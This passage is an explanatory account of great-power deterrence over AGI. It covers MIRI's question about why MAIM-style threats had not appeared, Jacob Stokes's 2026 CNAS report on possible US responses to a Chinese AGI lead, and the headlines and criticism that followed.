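In April 2025, MIRI asked why nobody was seeing threats or sabotage beyond export controls if states have such strong reasons to stop each other. Secret sabotage might have gone unnoticed, but a threat cannot deter a state that has not heard it. The most likely answer is that neither government was yet convinced that the other was close to building AI dangerous enough to warrant such action. If so, MAIM did not yet describe how the great powers behaved, though it might later.

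### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes reversed the usual assumption and considered what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. He assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI will come soon, but does not predict it. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. He also thinks AGI is becoming more important to the Chinese government but may never be its main goal in AI.

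The summary lists nine recommendations, and bombing is not among them. One is to run an exercise on when and how the United States might step in to prevent a Chinese AGI. Others are to prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and to set up channels for talking to China about AI.

Most headlines were about bombing, such as The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). The report discusses strikes as an option, and Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes its line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes wrote that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But he called military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a French translation in Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable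 de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*. "Consider" is therefore accurate, but someone who read only the headlines could easily think he had recommended an attack.

Stokes went somewhat further at an online event on 3 September. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Washington watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, replied that attacking data centres over what China might do with them would be extremely reckless and could start a war between nuclear powers.

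The Chinese news site Guancha reported the proposal the next day and used Hartung's criticism in its headline. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere and that technological competition is no reason to declare war. The article was the site's own commentary, so it is poor evidence of what China's leaders thought.

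The proposal was incomplete as a threat. No official made it, and it didn't specify what research China had to avoid or include a promise to leave Chinese data centres alone if China complied. The exercise Stokes recommends could help American officials settle those terms, as well as what evidence they would want and how much risk of war they would accept. It might also lead them to conclude that a strike was a bad idea. American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, so China would have little reason to treat such an exercise as a sign of a coming attack.
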